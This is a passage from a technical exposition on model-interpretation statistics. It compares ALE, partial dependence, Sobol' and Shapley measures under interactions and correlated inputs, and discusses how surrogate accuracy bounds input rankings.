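Partial dependence curves recover a(x) too, as Apley acknowledges. The case for ALE is that fitted models can be close to additive where there are data and far from additive elsewhere. Zhu and Apley use simulations with correlated inputs to test how much this matters.

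### Keeping the differences apart

Averaging within bins lets opposite effects cancel, as averaging does in a partial dependence curve, so the ALE curves for X_2 and X_3 are flat in the three-input example. Zhu and Apley therefore propose a total score that skips the averaging. They take one case's difference from each bin, join these end to end into a path, and repeat with the remaining cases until none are left. This gives about n/K paths, each with its own curve. The total score is the variance of the curves' heights over both input values and paths.

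The differences determine how each curve rises and falls but not its starting height. Zhu and Apley set all the curves to zero at one shared input value c, chosen to minimize the variance.

By the law of total variance, the score splits into two parts:

total score = Var(ALE_j(X_j)) + average over X_j of the variance among paths

The first part is the main-effect score, because the paths together use all the cases in each bin, so their curves average to the ALE curve. The second part is zero only if all the paths have the same curve, which happens only when X_j has no interactions. The total score is therefore never smaller than the main-effect score, and the gap between them indicates how strongly X_j interacts with other inputs.

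In the product example, the difference for each case is the bin width times X_2. If every path joins cases with similar values of X_2, the curves are almost straight lines with slopes between 0 and 1. With c = 1/2, their variance is 1/3 × 1/12 = 1/36, which is also the total variance of X_1.

Even when the inputs are independent and each path holds the other inputs fixed, the path score can exceed the total variance. The difference is the variance, across cases, of the gap between an ICE curve's average and its height at c. In the product example, the ICE curves are straight lines and c = 1/2 makes this gap zero in every case, but curves of other shapes may have no such c.

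There are other ways to build a total measure from ALE. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) defines a total-ALE effect that also differs from the usual total index. It also defines a second index based on the ratio of output changes to input changes. Software that reports a "total ALE" score should state which definition it uses.

### Quantile paths and connected paths

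The total score depends on which differences share a path. Zhu and Apley's simpler rule forms quantile paths by sorting the differences in each bin by size. The first path takes the smallest difference from every bin, the second takes the next smallest, and so on.

Sorting in this way gives the largest variance that any set of paths can have, because sums vary most when large values are added to large values. The result can be too high even for a simple model with independent inputs. Suppose the output is X_2 × |X_1|, where X_1 is uniform between −1 and 1 and X_2 is a fair coin scored ±1. Each ICE curve for X_1 is a V or an upside-down V, and the total variance of X_1 is 1/12. But in every bin, half the cases rise and half fall. One group of quantile paths therefore rises all the way and the other falls all the way, so the score is 1/3, four times the correct value.

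Rough models have a similar problem. A random forest's predictions have small, arbitrary jumps, so the differences within a bin vary even without a real interaction. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of σ in each of 100 bins and is independent between bins. If the paths join cases at random, the noise partly cancels, and its standard deviation over the whole range is 10σ. But a quantile path that is one standard deviation above average in every bin ends up 100σ above average.

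Connected paths reduce this by joining cases whose other inputs are similar. The algorithm chooses one other input and splits the cases in every bin at that input's median within the bin. It chooses the input for which the average differences in the two halves are furthest apart, since that input probably interacts with X_j. It then splits each half the same way until every part has one case per bin, and each part becomes a path.

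In one of Zhu and Apley's simulations, a random forest included an input that had no effect on the true response. The square root of that input's total score was 0.213 with quantile paths and 0.041 with connected paths. For a smooth neural network fitted to the same data, the two values were 0.022 and 0.021, so the choice of path made almost no difference.

### Bike rentals in Washington

Zhu and Apley's main example with real data uses 17,333 hourly counts of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They fitted a neural network with ten inputs to the logarithm of the count. Its cross-validated R² was about 0.93 after they converted the predictions back to counts. The table gives the square roots of the scores, using connected paths for the total.

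| Input | Main effect | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 1.233 | 1.983 |
| Working day | 0.090 | 0.561 |
| Feeling temperature | 0.262 | 0.363 |
| Quarter | 0.261 | 0.287 |
| Holiday | 0.025 | 0.268 |
| Month | 0.109 | 0.223 |
| Day of the week | 0.071 | 0.223 |
| Humidity | 0.076 | 0.135 |
| Wind speed | 0.034 | 0.082 |
| Weather situation | 0.061 | 0.074 |

Working day ranks fifth by main effect but second by total score. Measured as variance, its main effect is under 3% of its total score. To find the cause, Zhu and Apley computed its interaction with each of the other inputs and found that the strongest was with hour. Rentals peak in the morning and evening rush hours on working days but not on other days, so the effect of a working day is large at some hours but averages out to almost nothing. An analyst who ranked the inputs by main effect might drop working day, and would certainly drop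 holiday, which comes last.

They compared these results with permutation importance, which measures how much the squared prediction error grows when the analyst shuffles one input's values among the cases. Permutation importance also ranks hour first and working day second. Averaged squared SHAP values rank working day fourth, unsurprisingly, since they give little weight to interactions.

But the total score for hour looks too high. If hour were independent of the other inputs, its squared permutation score would be about twice its total variance, which would put that variance at about 1.75, yet the squared path score is 3.93. Connected paths didn't help, since quantile paths gave nearly the same square root, 1.982. One possible reason for the high score is that the algorithm sorts the categories of an input such as working day by their average difference before it splits them. If that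 order changes from bin to bin, a path can switch between working days and weekends and always follow the larger change. Hour is the top input on every measure, so the ranking is probably right, but the gap between its two scores may exaggerate its interactions.

### Scores that don't add up

Zhu and Apley list seven properties that an importance score should have, and deliberately leave out the requirement that the scores sum to the output variance. They argue that it conflicts with the recovery of additive terms. Take the model f = β_1X_1 + β_2X_2, where both inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 and have a correlation of ρ. Additive recovery gives scores of β_1² and β_2², which depend only on each input's own coefficient. But the output variance is

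β_1² + β_2² + 2ρβ_1β_2

If both coefficients are 1 and ρ is −0.95, the output variance is only 0.1. Scores that add up to this variance and treat the two inputs alike must be 0.05 each, which suggests that neither input has much influence. Yet raising X_1 by one unit while holding X_2 fixed raises the output by one unit. Zhu and Apley consider low scores especially misleading if someone could later break the correlation by controlling the two inputs separately.

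They accept that the right choice depends on how the analyst intends to use the scores. In the example, the two ALE scores are 1 each, so they sum to twenty times the output variance and can't serve as percentages of it. They also don't help the analyst choose which input to measure, because learning X_1 alone would remove only 2.5% of the output variance.

*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) nevertheless treats the variances of ALE terms as shares of the total variance and assigns the rest to a leftover. In this example, each input's share would be 1,000% and the leftover would be −1,900%. The shares are valid when the inputs are independent, because the ALE terms are then the uncorrelated terms of the Sobol'–Hoeffding decomposition. For dependent inputs, Apley found only the weaker property that an interaction term has flat ALE curves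 of its own. The terms can still be correlated, so their variances needn't sum to the total variance.

### Effects measured on different cases

Each section of an ALE curve comes from different cases. The left end of the curve for living area shows what extra space adds to the price of small houses, and the right end shows what it adds to the price of large ones. If living area interacts with inputs correlated with it, the whole curve may not describe any single house.

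Models with a simple interaction make this easy to see, and Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, used linear models with interactions to compare what partial dependence, ICE and ALE plots estimate. Apley's own example is f = X_1 × X_2, where both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 and have a correlation of ρ. The slope in X_1 is X_2, which averages ρz among the cases with X_1 = z. Integrating and centring gives

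ALE_1(x) = ρ(x² − 1)/2

(Apley's preprint omits the division by two.) With ρ = 0.9, the ALE curve falls by 1.8 between x = −2 and x = 0, then rises by 1.8 between x = 0 and x = 2. But every ICE curve is a straight line. For a case with X_2 = 1.5, moving X_1 from −2 to 2 raises the output by 6, while the ALE curve has the same value at both points.

The partial dependence curve is flat here, so its variance is zero, while the ALE curve is a parabola with variance ρ²/2, or about 0.41. Apley argues that the parabola may be more informative, since X_1 tends to have a positive effect where it is positive and a negative effect where it is negative. But Apley doubts that main effects mean much when inputs both interact and depend on each other, and calls the debate "largely academic" because nobody should interpret main effects without the interaction. This is a problem for any ranking based on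 the main-effect score, because the ranking doesn't show the interaction.

Unlike partial dependence, accumulated local effects require the categories of a categorical input to have an order, because they are calculated from differences between neighbouring categories. Zhu and Apley place categories with similar values of the other inputs next to each other.

### The choice of bins

Most published criticism of ALE concerns the bins. Narrow bins contain few cases, so their averages are noisy, while wide bins hide changes in the slope and move cases further from their observed values. According to *RHALE* (2023), no single width works well for certain functions. It proposes bins of varying width, chosen automatically from how much the local effects vary within each bin. It also displays that variation, which an ordinary ALE curve hides. *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical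 techniques* (2023) reviews these objections and warns that with quantile bins the plotted line may misrepresent the data.

*DALE* (2022) replaces the differences between bin edges with the model's slope at each observed case. The model is then evaluated only at observed cases, even when the bins are wide, and the analyst can change the bins without recomputing the slopes. The method needs a differentiable model, so it does not work with ordinary tree ensembles.

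Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, worked out how much the bins reduce accuracy. The sampling variance of a partial dependence curve shrinks in proportion to 1/n. That of an ALE curve with K bins shrinks roughly in proportion to K/n, because each bin average uses only about n/K cases and the errors add up along the curve. As with a centred partial dependence curve, this error disappears for an input without interactions, provided every bin contains some cases.

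They tested both curves on the Friedman function, using boosted trees, 1,250 observations and 100 grid points. The table shows the variance of the estimated curve for X_1 across repeated data sets, averaged over the grid.

| Model and cases used for the curve | Partial dependence | ALE |
|---|---|---|
| Well-tuned trees, all 1,250 training cases | 0.022 | 0.034 |
| Well-tuned trees, 250 held-out cases | 0.028 | 0.094 |
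| Overfitted trees, all 1,250 training cases | 0.086 | 1.025 |

With 250 cases and about 100 bins, each average is based on only two or three cases, so it is noisy. The noise is worse for the overfitted trees, because their predictions jump between neighbouring points and ALE is computed entirely from differences over such short distances. As with partial dependence, this noise biases the main-effect score upwards. Because the inputs in this test are independent, ALE would have added noise without any benefit.

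### Cost

An ALE curve for one input takes two predictions per case, or 2n for n cases, however many bins the analyst uses. The path scores reuse the same predictions. A partial dependence curve drawn from all the cases at K grid points takes K × n predictions, which is 25 times as many when K is 50. For the ten inputs in the bike example, ALE takes about 347,000 predictions and partial dependence takes about 8.7 million.

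Apley timed ALE and partial dependence on census data for 30,162 people, using a model made of 6,000 boosted trees. Each ALE curve took about 9 seconds and each partial dependence curve about 9 minutes, and the two sets of curves were nearly identical. In the bike example, Zhu and Apley needed under a second per input for quantile paths and about 3 seconds for connected paths. Across that example and one of their simulations, permutation importance with 50 shuffles took between 10 seconds and a minute per input, and SHAP values took 12 to 40 minutes.

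The comparison with partial dependence assumes that both methods use every case. With a background sample of 500 cases and 20 grid points, partial dependence would need 100,000 predictions for the ten bike inputs, fewer than ALE needs with every case. ALE would need 1,000 predictions per input if it used the same 500 cases, but with 20 bins, the average in each bin would come from 25 cases.

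## Correlated inputs: how the measures disagree

When inputs are correlated, the partial dependence curve differs from the conditional average. Its variance therefore no longer gives the first-order index and can be far above or below it.

### A linear model with an unused input

In this example, f = X_1 + 0 × X_2 + 0.5 × X_3, where all three inputs are standard normal. X_1 and X_2 have a correlation of 0.9, and X_3 is independent of both. The output variance is 1.25. The table gives every measure as a variance, before division by 1.25.

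| Measure | X_1 | X_2 | X_3 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence variance | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | How much does the average output vary if only this input moves? |
| ALE variance | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | The same, using only small moves from realistic cases |
| First-order | 1 | 0.81 | 0.25 | How much variance does learning this input alone remove? |
| Total | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 | How much variance remains when all the other inputs are known? |
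| Shapley effect | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.25 | What is this input's share of the output variance? |

The partial dependence curve of X_2 is flat because the model ignores X_2, but X_2 still carries information about X_1. Knowing X_2 removes 0.81 of the variance of X_1 and leaves 0.19, which is the total effect of X_1.

If an engineer has to leave one of the three inputs out of a surrogate, dropping X_2 reduces accuracy the least. Dropping X_1 does less harm than dropping X_3, because X_2 can largely replace X_1 but nothing can replace X_3. The total index therefore ranks X_3 first. The first-order variance of X_1 exceeds its total variance, which is impossible with independent inputs.

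Partial dependence variance can also be larger than first-order variance. Zhu and Apley derive the general formulas for a linear model with coefficients β_1 and β_2 and a correlation of ρ between the two inputs. The partial dependence and ALE variances of X_1 are both β_1², its first-order variance is (β_1 + ρβ_2)², and its total variance is β_1²(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.9 and f = 0.9X_1 − X_2, the partial dependence variance of X_1 is 0.81 and its first-order variance is zero. Raising X_1 by one unit with X_2 fixed adds 0.9 to the output, but cases with a higher X_1 also tend to have a higher X_2, which cancels that increase on average, so knowing X_1 alone doesn't help predict the output.

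### Variances that are not shares

Like ALE scores, partial dependence variances are not shares of the output variance when inputs are correlated. Suppose f = X_1 + X_2, where each input has variance 1 and their correlation is −0.9. The output variance is 0.2, but each partial dependence variance is 1, so each input's "share" would be 500%.

The 500% means that if the engineer fixes X_2 at its mean and lets X_1 vary as before, the squared error is five times the output variance, because X_2 no longer offsets X_1. For any additive model, an input's partial dependence variance is the squared error from fixing that input at a value where its curve equals its average.

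Correlation also breaks the check for interactions that subtracts the sum of the first-order indices from 1. With a correlation of +0.9, the output variance is 3.8 and the partial dependence variances sum to 2. An analyst who treats these as first-order variances would conclude that interactions account for 47% of the output variance, although the model has no interactions. At −0.9, the same calculation gives −900%.

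Applying the formulas of the Sobol'–Hoeffding decomposition unchanged to correlated inputs can produce an interaction that is only an artefact of the correlation. Hart and Gremaud work through the example of X_1 + X_2 with a positive correlation. If the correlation is 0.9, the average output given X_1 is 1.9X_1, and the same holds for X_2, so the two one-input terms add up to 1.9 times the output. The formulas then add an interaction term of −0.9(X_1 + X_2) to cancel the excess. If each term's share is its covariance with the output, divided by the output's variance, the shares are 95%, 95% and −90%, which sum to 100%.

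When inputs are correlated, an input's total index is still the smallest possible error without that input, but total indices no longer limit the error from dropping several inputs. In this example each total index is 5%, but the two inputs together account for all the variance, so the engineer can drop either one but not both. Hart and Gremaud also note that the engineer can do better than fixing an input at a constant. Fixing X_2 at zero gives a relative squared error of 26%, whereas replacing it with 0.9X_1 gives 5%, the lowest possible.

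### Predictions where there are no data

So far the analyst has known f exactly. A model fitted to data may be accurate only near those data, but a partial dependence curve also uses the model's predictions elsewhere. If two normal inputs have a correlation of 0.9 and the analyst combines their values independently, about 35% of the combinations fall outside the ellipse that contains 99% of real cases. For some inputs, certain combinations are impossible. Mase and colleagues mention people who graduated from high school before they were born and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic.

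Hooker and Mentch (2019; revised version with Zhou, 2021) argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that extrapolation explains many misleading importance scores. They mainly criticize permutation importance, but they extend the criticism to partial dependence and ICE curves, which also evaluate the model at input combinations unlike those in the training data.

In Hooker and Mentch's main simulation, the output is a weighted sum of ten uniform inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs have a coefficient of 1, and the other coefficients range from 0 to 1.5. With 2,000 observations and independent inputs, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all ranked the inputs correctly. When the first two inputs were given a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for the forests and networks placed those two above the other three inputs with the same coefficient, and often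 above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. The order stayed correct for linear regression, which extrapolates correctly, so the permutation score itself did not cause the errors.

In a variant where the correlated inputs had coefficients of 0.8, the error disappeared in larger samples when the correlation was weak, but remained at 5,000 observations when it was strong.

A simpler example shows how a random forest can produce a sloping partial dependence curve for an irrelevant input. The output is X_1 plus noise, X_2 has no effect, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. The 200 observations lie along a diagonal band, so the corner where X_1 is high and X_2 is low is empty. In that corner, each tree predicts the average output of the observations in whichever box extends into it. In some trees that box contains cases with a high X_1, and in others it contains cases with a low X_2, which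 also have a low X_1. The forest averages the trees, so its prediction in the corner is too low and rises with X_2 when X_1 is held fixed. As a result, the partial dependence curve for X_2 slopes upwards.

Across 100 fitted neural networks, by contrast, the predictions agreed near the data but varied widely away from them. The ICE curves in these experiments followed the true relationship reasonably well where there were data but could depart far from it elsewhere.

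A dishonest modeller can also exploit extrapolation. Mase and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which an algorithm made unfair predictions for real people but harmless ones for artificial combinations of inputs, so it appeared fair under two popular explanation methods. The same trick could flatten a partial dependence curve.

A surrogate for a simulator can avoid this problem if the engineer spreads the runs over the whole range of every input. The surrogate then has data in the corners too, even if the inputs are correlated in the distribution used for the sensitivity analysis. This works only if the simulator gives sensible output in those corners.

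### The argument over conditional methods

Hooker and Mentch recommend methods that stay close to the data. The analyst can replace an input's values with draws from its distribution given the other inputs, or drop the input, refit the model and see how much accuracy falls. Two other methods refit the model after shuffling the input's values or redrawing them from that conditional distribution. In their simulations, all four methods ranked the inputs the same way, apart from random variation.

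These methods also assigned less importance to correlated inputs, which Hooker and Mentch call the "compensation effect". For a linear model, each method estimates the input's total variance, up to a factor of two. The total variance is the squared coefficient times the variance the input has left once the other inputs are known. In the three-input example, it is 0.19 for X_1 and 0.25 for X_3, although the coefficient of X_1 is twice as large.

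The choice of measure can change which inputs an analyst keeps. Hooker and Mentch fitted a random forest with 14 inputs to hourly bike rentals. Temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but not when they shuffled temperature and refitted the model, presumably because other inputs, such as the month, contain much of the same information. An analyst who kept only the top inputs by ordinary permutation might have chosen temperature over the year.

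Zhu and Apley accept the argument about extrapolation but consider understating an important input just as serious. As the correlation between X_1 and X_2 approaches 1 or −1, both total indices fall to zero, even if the two inputs together determine almost the whole output. They also object that redrawing an input conditionally requires finding cases that are similar in all the correlated inputs, and that with many such inputs the groups of "similar" cases become so wide that the model extrapolates again.

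Hooker and Mentch already concede much of this. They suggest dividing out the compensation effect for linear models and removing correlated inputs in pairs for other models. The rest of the disagreement is about the purpose of the score. A low conditional score correctly indicates that the model can do without an input as long as the inputs correlated with it remain. Zhu and Apley want to know how strongly the fitted function responds to the input, and the conditional score is wrong for that purpose.

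### Two simulations with correlated inputs

Zhu and Apley ran two simulations to find out how much extrapolation matters. They compared their ALE scores with permutation importance and with marginal Shapley scores, which are averages of squared SHAP values computed by drawing the unknown inputs independently of the known ones. The latter two measures evaluate the model at the same kinds of unrealistic input combinations as a partial dependence curve. Neither simulation included partial dependence variance itself.

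The first used 200 observations of X_1 + X_2² plus noise. The two inputs lay close to the line X_1 = X_2 between 0 and 1, with a correlation of about 0.97. Zhu and Apley generated 100 such data sets and fitted a neural network to each. The table shows the square roots of the scores, with standard deviations across the 100 networks in brackets.

| Score | X_1 | X_2 | Most uneven pair |
|---|---|---|---|
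| ALE main effect | 0.288 (0.036) | 0.307 (0.031) | 0.202 and 0.379 |
| Permutation | 0.474 (0.130) | 0.513 (0.187) | 0.201 and 0.930 |
| Marginal Shapley | 0.301 (0.067) | 0.328 (0.132) | 0.689 and 0.005 |

The correct values for the ALE and Shapley scores are 0.293 and 0.304. Permutation scores are larger by a factor of √2. All the methods come fairly close on average, but an analyst has only one data set. In the worst case, the Shapley scores assigned nearly all the importance to X_1 and none to X_2, even though the networks were about as accurate as the noise allows.

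This is indirect evidence against partial dependence variance. If a model is additive everywhere, the marginal Shapley score equals the partial dependence variance, so both scores estimate the same quantity here. But a fitted network is not exactly additive away from the data, and the two scores combine its errors differently. A partial dependence curve averages over all background cases before the analyst takes the variance, so errors that differ from case to case partly cancel, but an error that runs in the same direction in most cases, like the forest's in the empty corner, does not.

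The second simulation had 10,000 observations and four uniform inputs:

Y = 4X_1 + 3.87X_2² + 2.97 L(X_3) + 13.86(X_1 − 0.5)(X_2 − 0.5) + noise

Here L is an S-shaped curve that rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The correlation is 0.9 between X_2 and X_3 and 0.2 between X_1 and X_3. X_4 has no effect. Zhu and Apley chose the coefficients so that each of the four terms has a variance of 4/3, so X_1 and X_2 should tie on a total score, ahead of X_3. They fitted a neural network, boosted trees and a random forest, all with a cross-validated R² of about 0.97, close to the maximum possible. Each cell gives the square roots of the scores for X_1, X_2 and X_3, and the last row gives the values for the true function.

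| Model | ALE total, connected paths | Permutation | Marginal Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.633, 1.633, 1.140 | 2.306, 2.322, 1.578 | 1.311, 1.336, 1.130 |
| Boosted trees | 1.652, 1.564, 1.169 | 2.293, 2.043, 1.767 | 1.301, 1.200, 1.230 |
| Random forest | 1.685, 1.648, 1.237 | 2.292, 1.865, 2.007 | 1.276, 1.049, 1.370 |
| True function | 1.633, 1.633, 1.155 | 2.309, 2.309, 1.633 | 1.291, 1.291, 1.155 |

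For the neural network, all three methods rank X_1 and X_2 above X_3. For the random forest, permutation importance ranks X_3 above X_2, and the Shapley score ranks X_3 first. Both tree models, the random forest and the boosted trees, attribute some of X_2's effect to X_3, which is correlated with it. When Zhu and Apley tested the models on data with independent inputs, the boosted trees and especially the forest predicted much less accurately than the network. Cross-validation can't reveal this weakness, because the held-out cases have the same correlations as the training cases.

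The table reports a single data set, which Zhu and Apley describe as typical. They designed both the method and the test, and they left out conditional methods, which they had already rejected on theoretical grounds. But the pattern agrees with what Hooker and Mentch found in different simulations. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, by Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, also identifies extrapolation as the problem and proposes both conditional scores and restricted ALE designs to reduce it.

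### Correlated inputs as one group

The simplest remedy is to treat correlated inputs as a single input with several components. The partial dependence function of a group u is the average output when the group has the value x_u and the other inputs follow their own joint distribution:

PD_u(x_u) = E[f(x_u, X_−u)]

If the group is independent of the remaining inputs, the group's partial dependence function equals the conditional average E[f | X_u], by the same argument as for a single independent input. Its variance is then the group's first-order variance, however strongly the inputs within the group depend on each other.

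In the three-input example, the first-order, total and Shapley measures all give a variance of 1 for the group of X_1 and X_2 and 0.25 for X_3, so the measures in the first table differed only in how they divided credit within the group. If all the groups are independent of each other, the check for interactions also works again, now for interactions between groups.

The analyst should evaluate the model at observed combinations of the group's inputs, not on a grid, to stay close to the data. With 500 such combinations and 100 background cases, each group requires 50,000 predictions. The variance can be calculated without plotting the partial dependence function, which is hard to plot for groups of three or more inputs.

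Hooker and Mentch call joint removal the most reliable check they know for the compensation effect, and point out that joint importance cannot be recovered from any set of one-input scores. However, joint removal does not rank the inputs within a group. In a typical observational data set, most of the inputs may also be correlated, and the analyst learns very little from a single group that contains nearly all of them.

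### Decompositions for dependent inputs

Another remedy is to change the decomposition so that it allows for dependence between inputs. Giles Hooker proposed this in 2007, building on work by Charles Stone from 1994. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) sets out the definition. The output is still a sum of terms for single inputs, pairs and larger sets. Each term must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own inputs, so the term for a pair can't contain anything that either input could explain alone. Terms for different inputs may be correlated with each other.

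For X_1 + X_2 with correlated inputs, this decomposition gives the terms X_1 and X_2 and no interaction, unlike the Sobol'–Hoeffding formulas used unchanged. An input the model does not use gets a term of zero. For additive models, the variances of the one-input terms therefore equal those of the partial dependence and ALE curves.

They separate once correlated inputs interact. Take Apley's example again, f = X_1 × X_2, with normal inputs of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The average output given X_1 is 0.9X_1². The two one-input terms have the same form, a(x² − 1), and together they have to reproduce that average. The term for X_2 contributes 0.81a(X_1² − 1) to it, so 1.81a = 0.9 and a is about 0.50. The main effect of X_1 then has four different variances:

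| Measure | Variance for X_1 |
|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 |
| ALE | 0.41 |
| Generalised decomposition | 0.49 |
| First-order | 1.62 |

The four values range from 0% to 90% of the output variance, which is 1.81. All four come from the true function, so the differences are not due to estimation error.

The generalised decomposition is hard to compute. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) notes that it generally has no closed-form solution when inputs are dependent. Hooker's own method needed an estimate of the joint density of all the inputs, and Hooker and Mentch think such an estimate is unlikely to be accurate in high dimensions. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still calls the computation an open problem, and uses TreeHFD, an algorithm that estimates the terms from a tree ensemble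 and a sample of data.

Ferrere and colleagues found an explicit set of building blocks for continuous inputs. For a pair of inputs, each block is a product of two polynomials, one in each input, divided by the pair's joint density. When the analyst averages a block times any function of X_1, the density cancels and leaves a product of two integrals. One is the integral of the polynomial in X_2, which is zero by construction, so the block is uncorrelated with every function of X_1 and, by the same argument, of X_2. The analyst can then estimate the decomposition by regressing the model's predictions on these blocks. In their experiments, terms with one or two inputs often captured most of the output variance.

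But their theory requires the density to stay above some positive minimum throughout a rectangular region, so it doesn't cover inputs with impossible combinations, such as egg-carrying male turtles. Strong correlation pushes the density close to zero in the corners of the region, and dividing by a tiny estimated density is likely to be unstable. They present their estimator as a proof of concept and leave the study of its convergence to later work.

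Even with an exact decomposition, it isn't clear how to score the inputs, because the variances of its terms may not sum to the output variance and covariance shares can be negative. Ruess prefers Shapley effects for this reason, and adds that an earlier version of the theory excludes even correlated normal inputs.

### Transforming to independent inputs

The analyst can also rewrite the model in terms of independent inputs. With a correlation of 0.9, X_2 has the same distribution as 0.9X_1 + 0.44Z, where Z is a normal input, independent of X_1, that represents the part of X_2 that X_1 doesn't determine. The model becomes a function of X_1, Z and X_3, so all the results for independent inputs apply, including the equality between partial dependence variance and the first-order index. Every evaluation also uses a realistic pair of X_1 and X_2, so the fitted model doesn't have to extrapolate.

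The result depends on which input comes first. In the three-input example, starting from X_1 gives X_1 a variance of 1 and the new part of X_2 a variance of 0, while starting from X_2 gives X_2 a variance of 0.81 and the new part of X_1 a variance of 0.19. The choice is arbitrary unless the inputs have a natural order, for example because one is set before the other.

In *Sharp inequalities between variance-based dependent sensitivity indices and Shapley effects*, Lamboni (2026) removes the arbitrariness by averaging over the possible orders. Averaging the two results above gives 0.595 for X_1 and 0.405 for X_2, which are their Shapley effects. Lamboni's indices equal the Shapley effects for every linear model with normal inputs, provided no input is an exact combination of the others. For other models, the Shapley effect lies between Lamboni's main and total indices.

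The analyst has to know the distribution of each input given the others, which is realistic for a simulator with a chosen input distribution but difficult for observational data. The number of model runs also grows quickly with the number of inputs. By Lamboni's formula, ten mutually dependent inputs need up to 5,040 times as many runs as the sample size, or about five million runs for a sample of 1,000, which is feasible only with a surrogate.

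### What evidence could decide

Mase and colleagues argue that comparing algorithms cannot settle which definition of importance is right, because there are no true attributions to check the results against. This is correct for the first table in this section, where all five rows are exact and more data would not change them. An analyst has to choose among them according to whether the aim is to measure an input, drop it, fix it or divide up the variance.

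Experiments can show which measures an analyst can estimate reliably from a fitted model. A fair test would use known functions and input distributions, vary the correlation, sample size and type of model, and compare each estimate with the true value of the measure it estimates. It should include partial dependence variance and the conditional methods, which Zhu and Apley's simulations left out. Their second simulation would be a good starting point because the true partial dependence variances of X_1, X_2 and X_3 are all 4/3, so a clear ranking of the three by this measure would be an error.

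The analyst can fit several kinds of model with similar accuracy and compare their partial dependence rankings. If the rankings differ, the data don't determine the ranking. Agreement is less conclusive, because the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. With a simulator, the engineer can run it at some of the unrealistic input combinations and compare the results with the surrogate's predictions. To do the same check for house prices, the analyst would need sales of unusual houses, such as small ones with many rooms.

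## Whether the ranking describes the surrogate or the system

An engineer who ranks inputs by partial dependence variance usually computes the curves from a surrogate but wants a ranking for the simulator. The two rankings can differ even when the inputs are independent. How far they can differ depends on the size of the surrogate's error and on which inputs that error involves.

Palar and colleagues require their surrogates to have a validation R² above 0.95, so on runs not used for fitting, the mean squared prediction error is under 5% of the output variance. They leave the remaining uncertainty to future work. For independent inputs, a short calculation shows what this threshold guarantees.

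### How far an error can move an input

Let f be the simulator, f̂ the surrogate and e = f̂ − f the error. Because averaging is linear, the surrogate's partial dependence curve is the simulator's curve plus the error's own curve. The standard deviation of a sum differs from that of its first part by at most the standard deviation of the second. The error's curve is also just one term in the decomposition of e, so it varies no more than e as a whole:

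|sd(PD_j of f̂) − sd(PD_j of f)| ≤ sd(PD_j of e) ≤ sd(e)

The surrogate can therefore overstate the standard deviation of one input's curve, or understate that of another, by up to sd(e), but the two errors can't both be that large at once. If a and b are the standard deviations of the error's curves for the two inputs, then a² + b² is at most Var(e), so a + b is at most √2 × sd(e). The order of two inputs is guaranteed only if the standard deviations of their curves differ by more than √2 × sd(e).

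The validation R² supplies the missing number, since sd(e) is at most √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the output.

| Validation R² | Largest apparent share of output variance for an inert input | Gap that guarantees the order, in output standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.32 |
| 0.97 | 3% | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.045 |

A gap of 0.32 is large. Suppose the output is the sum of two independent inputs that each account for half of its variance. A surrogate that makes the first effect 22% too strong and the second 22% too weak still has an R² of 0.95, but the inputs account for 71% and 29% of the variance in its predictions. On the Friedman function, an R² of about 0.99 is enough to guarantee that X_4 ranks above X_1. X_3 and X_5 have nearly equal effects, so R² would have to exceed 0.9999 to guarantee that X_3 ranks above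 X_5.

*Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (Panin, 2019) proves similar bounds for the indices themselves. The error in any first-order or total index is at most √(1 − R²), or 0.22 at an R² of 0.95. If the true index is zero, the estimate is at most 1 − R², so at the same R², an input with an estimated total index above 0.05 must have some effect on the simulator. These bounds hold for every type of surrogate and every way of choosing the training runs, provided the engineer measures R² on fresh runs drawn from the input distribution.

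Panin also showed that these bounds are attainable. In one example, two inputs truly account for 25% and 75% of the output variance, while a surrogate with an R² of 0.75 gives them 75% and 25%.

In this worst case, the whole error falls on the effects of the two inputs being compared and pushes them in opposite directions. Errors usually spread over many terms. Ten inputs, for example, have 55 single-input and pairwise terms. If an error equal to 5% of the output variance were spread evenly over them, an input with no effect would appear to account for 0.09% of the variance, instead of the 5% it would if the whole error fell on it. Some errors also don't change the ranking, as when a heavily smoothed surrogate flattens every curve by the same proportion.

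Some evidence on typical errors comes from reduced-basis surrogates, which solve a simulator's own equations approximately and can supply an error bound for each prediction. *Confidence intervals for sensitivity indices using reduced-basis metamodels* (2011) uses these bounds to calculate the lowest and highest possible values of an index. It then resamples the predictions to include the sampling error from estimating the index with a finite number of points. *Certified metamodels for sensitivity indices estimation* (2011) constructs intervals for first-order indices from the same two sources of error. On the benchmark in *Goal-oriented error estimation for the reduced basis method* (2013), with a sample size of 1,000, the uncertainty from the surrogate was very small compared with the sampling error. But most surrogates don't provide guaranteed error bounds for individual predictions, and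 Panin considers the method computationally demanding.

### Wind direction and wave height

Palar and colleagues modelled the side-to-side bending moment at the base of a wind turbine's tower. They fitted a polynomial chaos expansion to 2,000 runs, with an R² of 0.97 on 500 others. At that accuracy, the order of two inputs is certain only if the standard deviations of their partial dependence curves differ by more than 0.24 output standard deviations.

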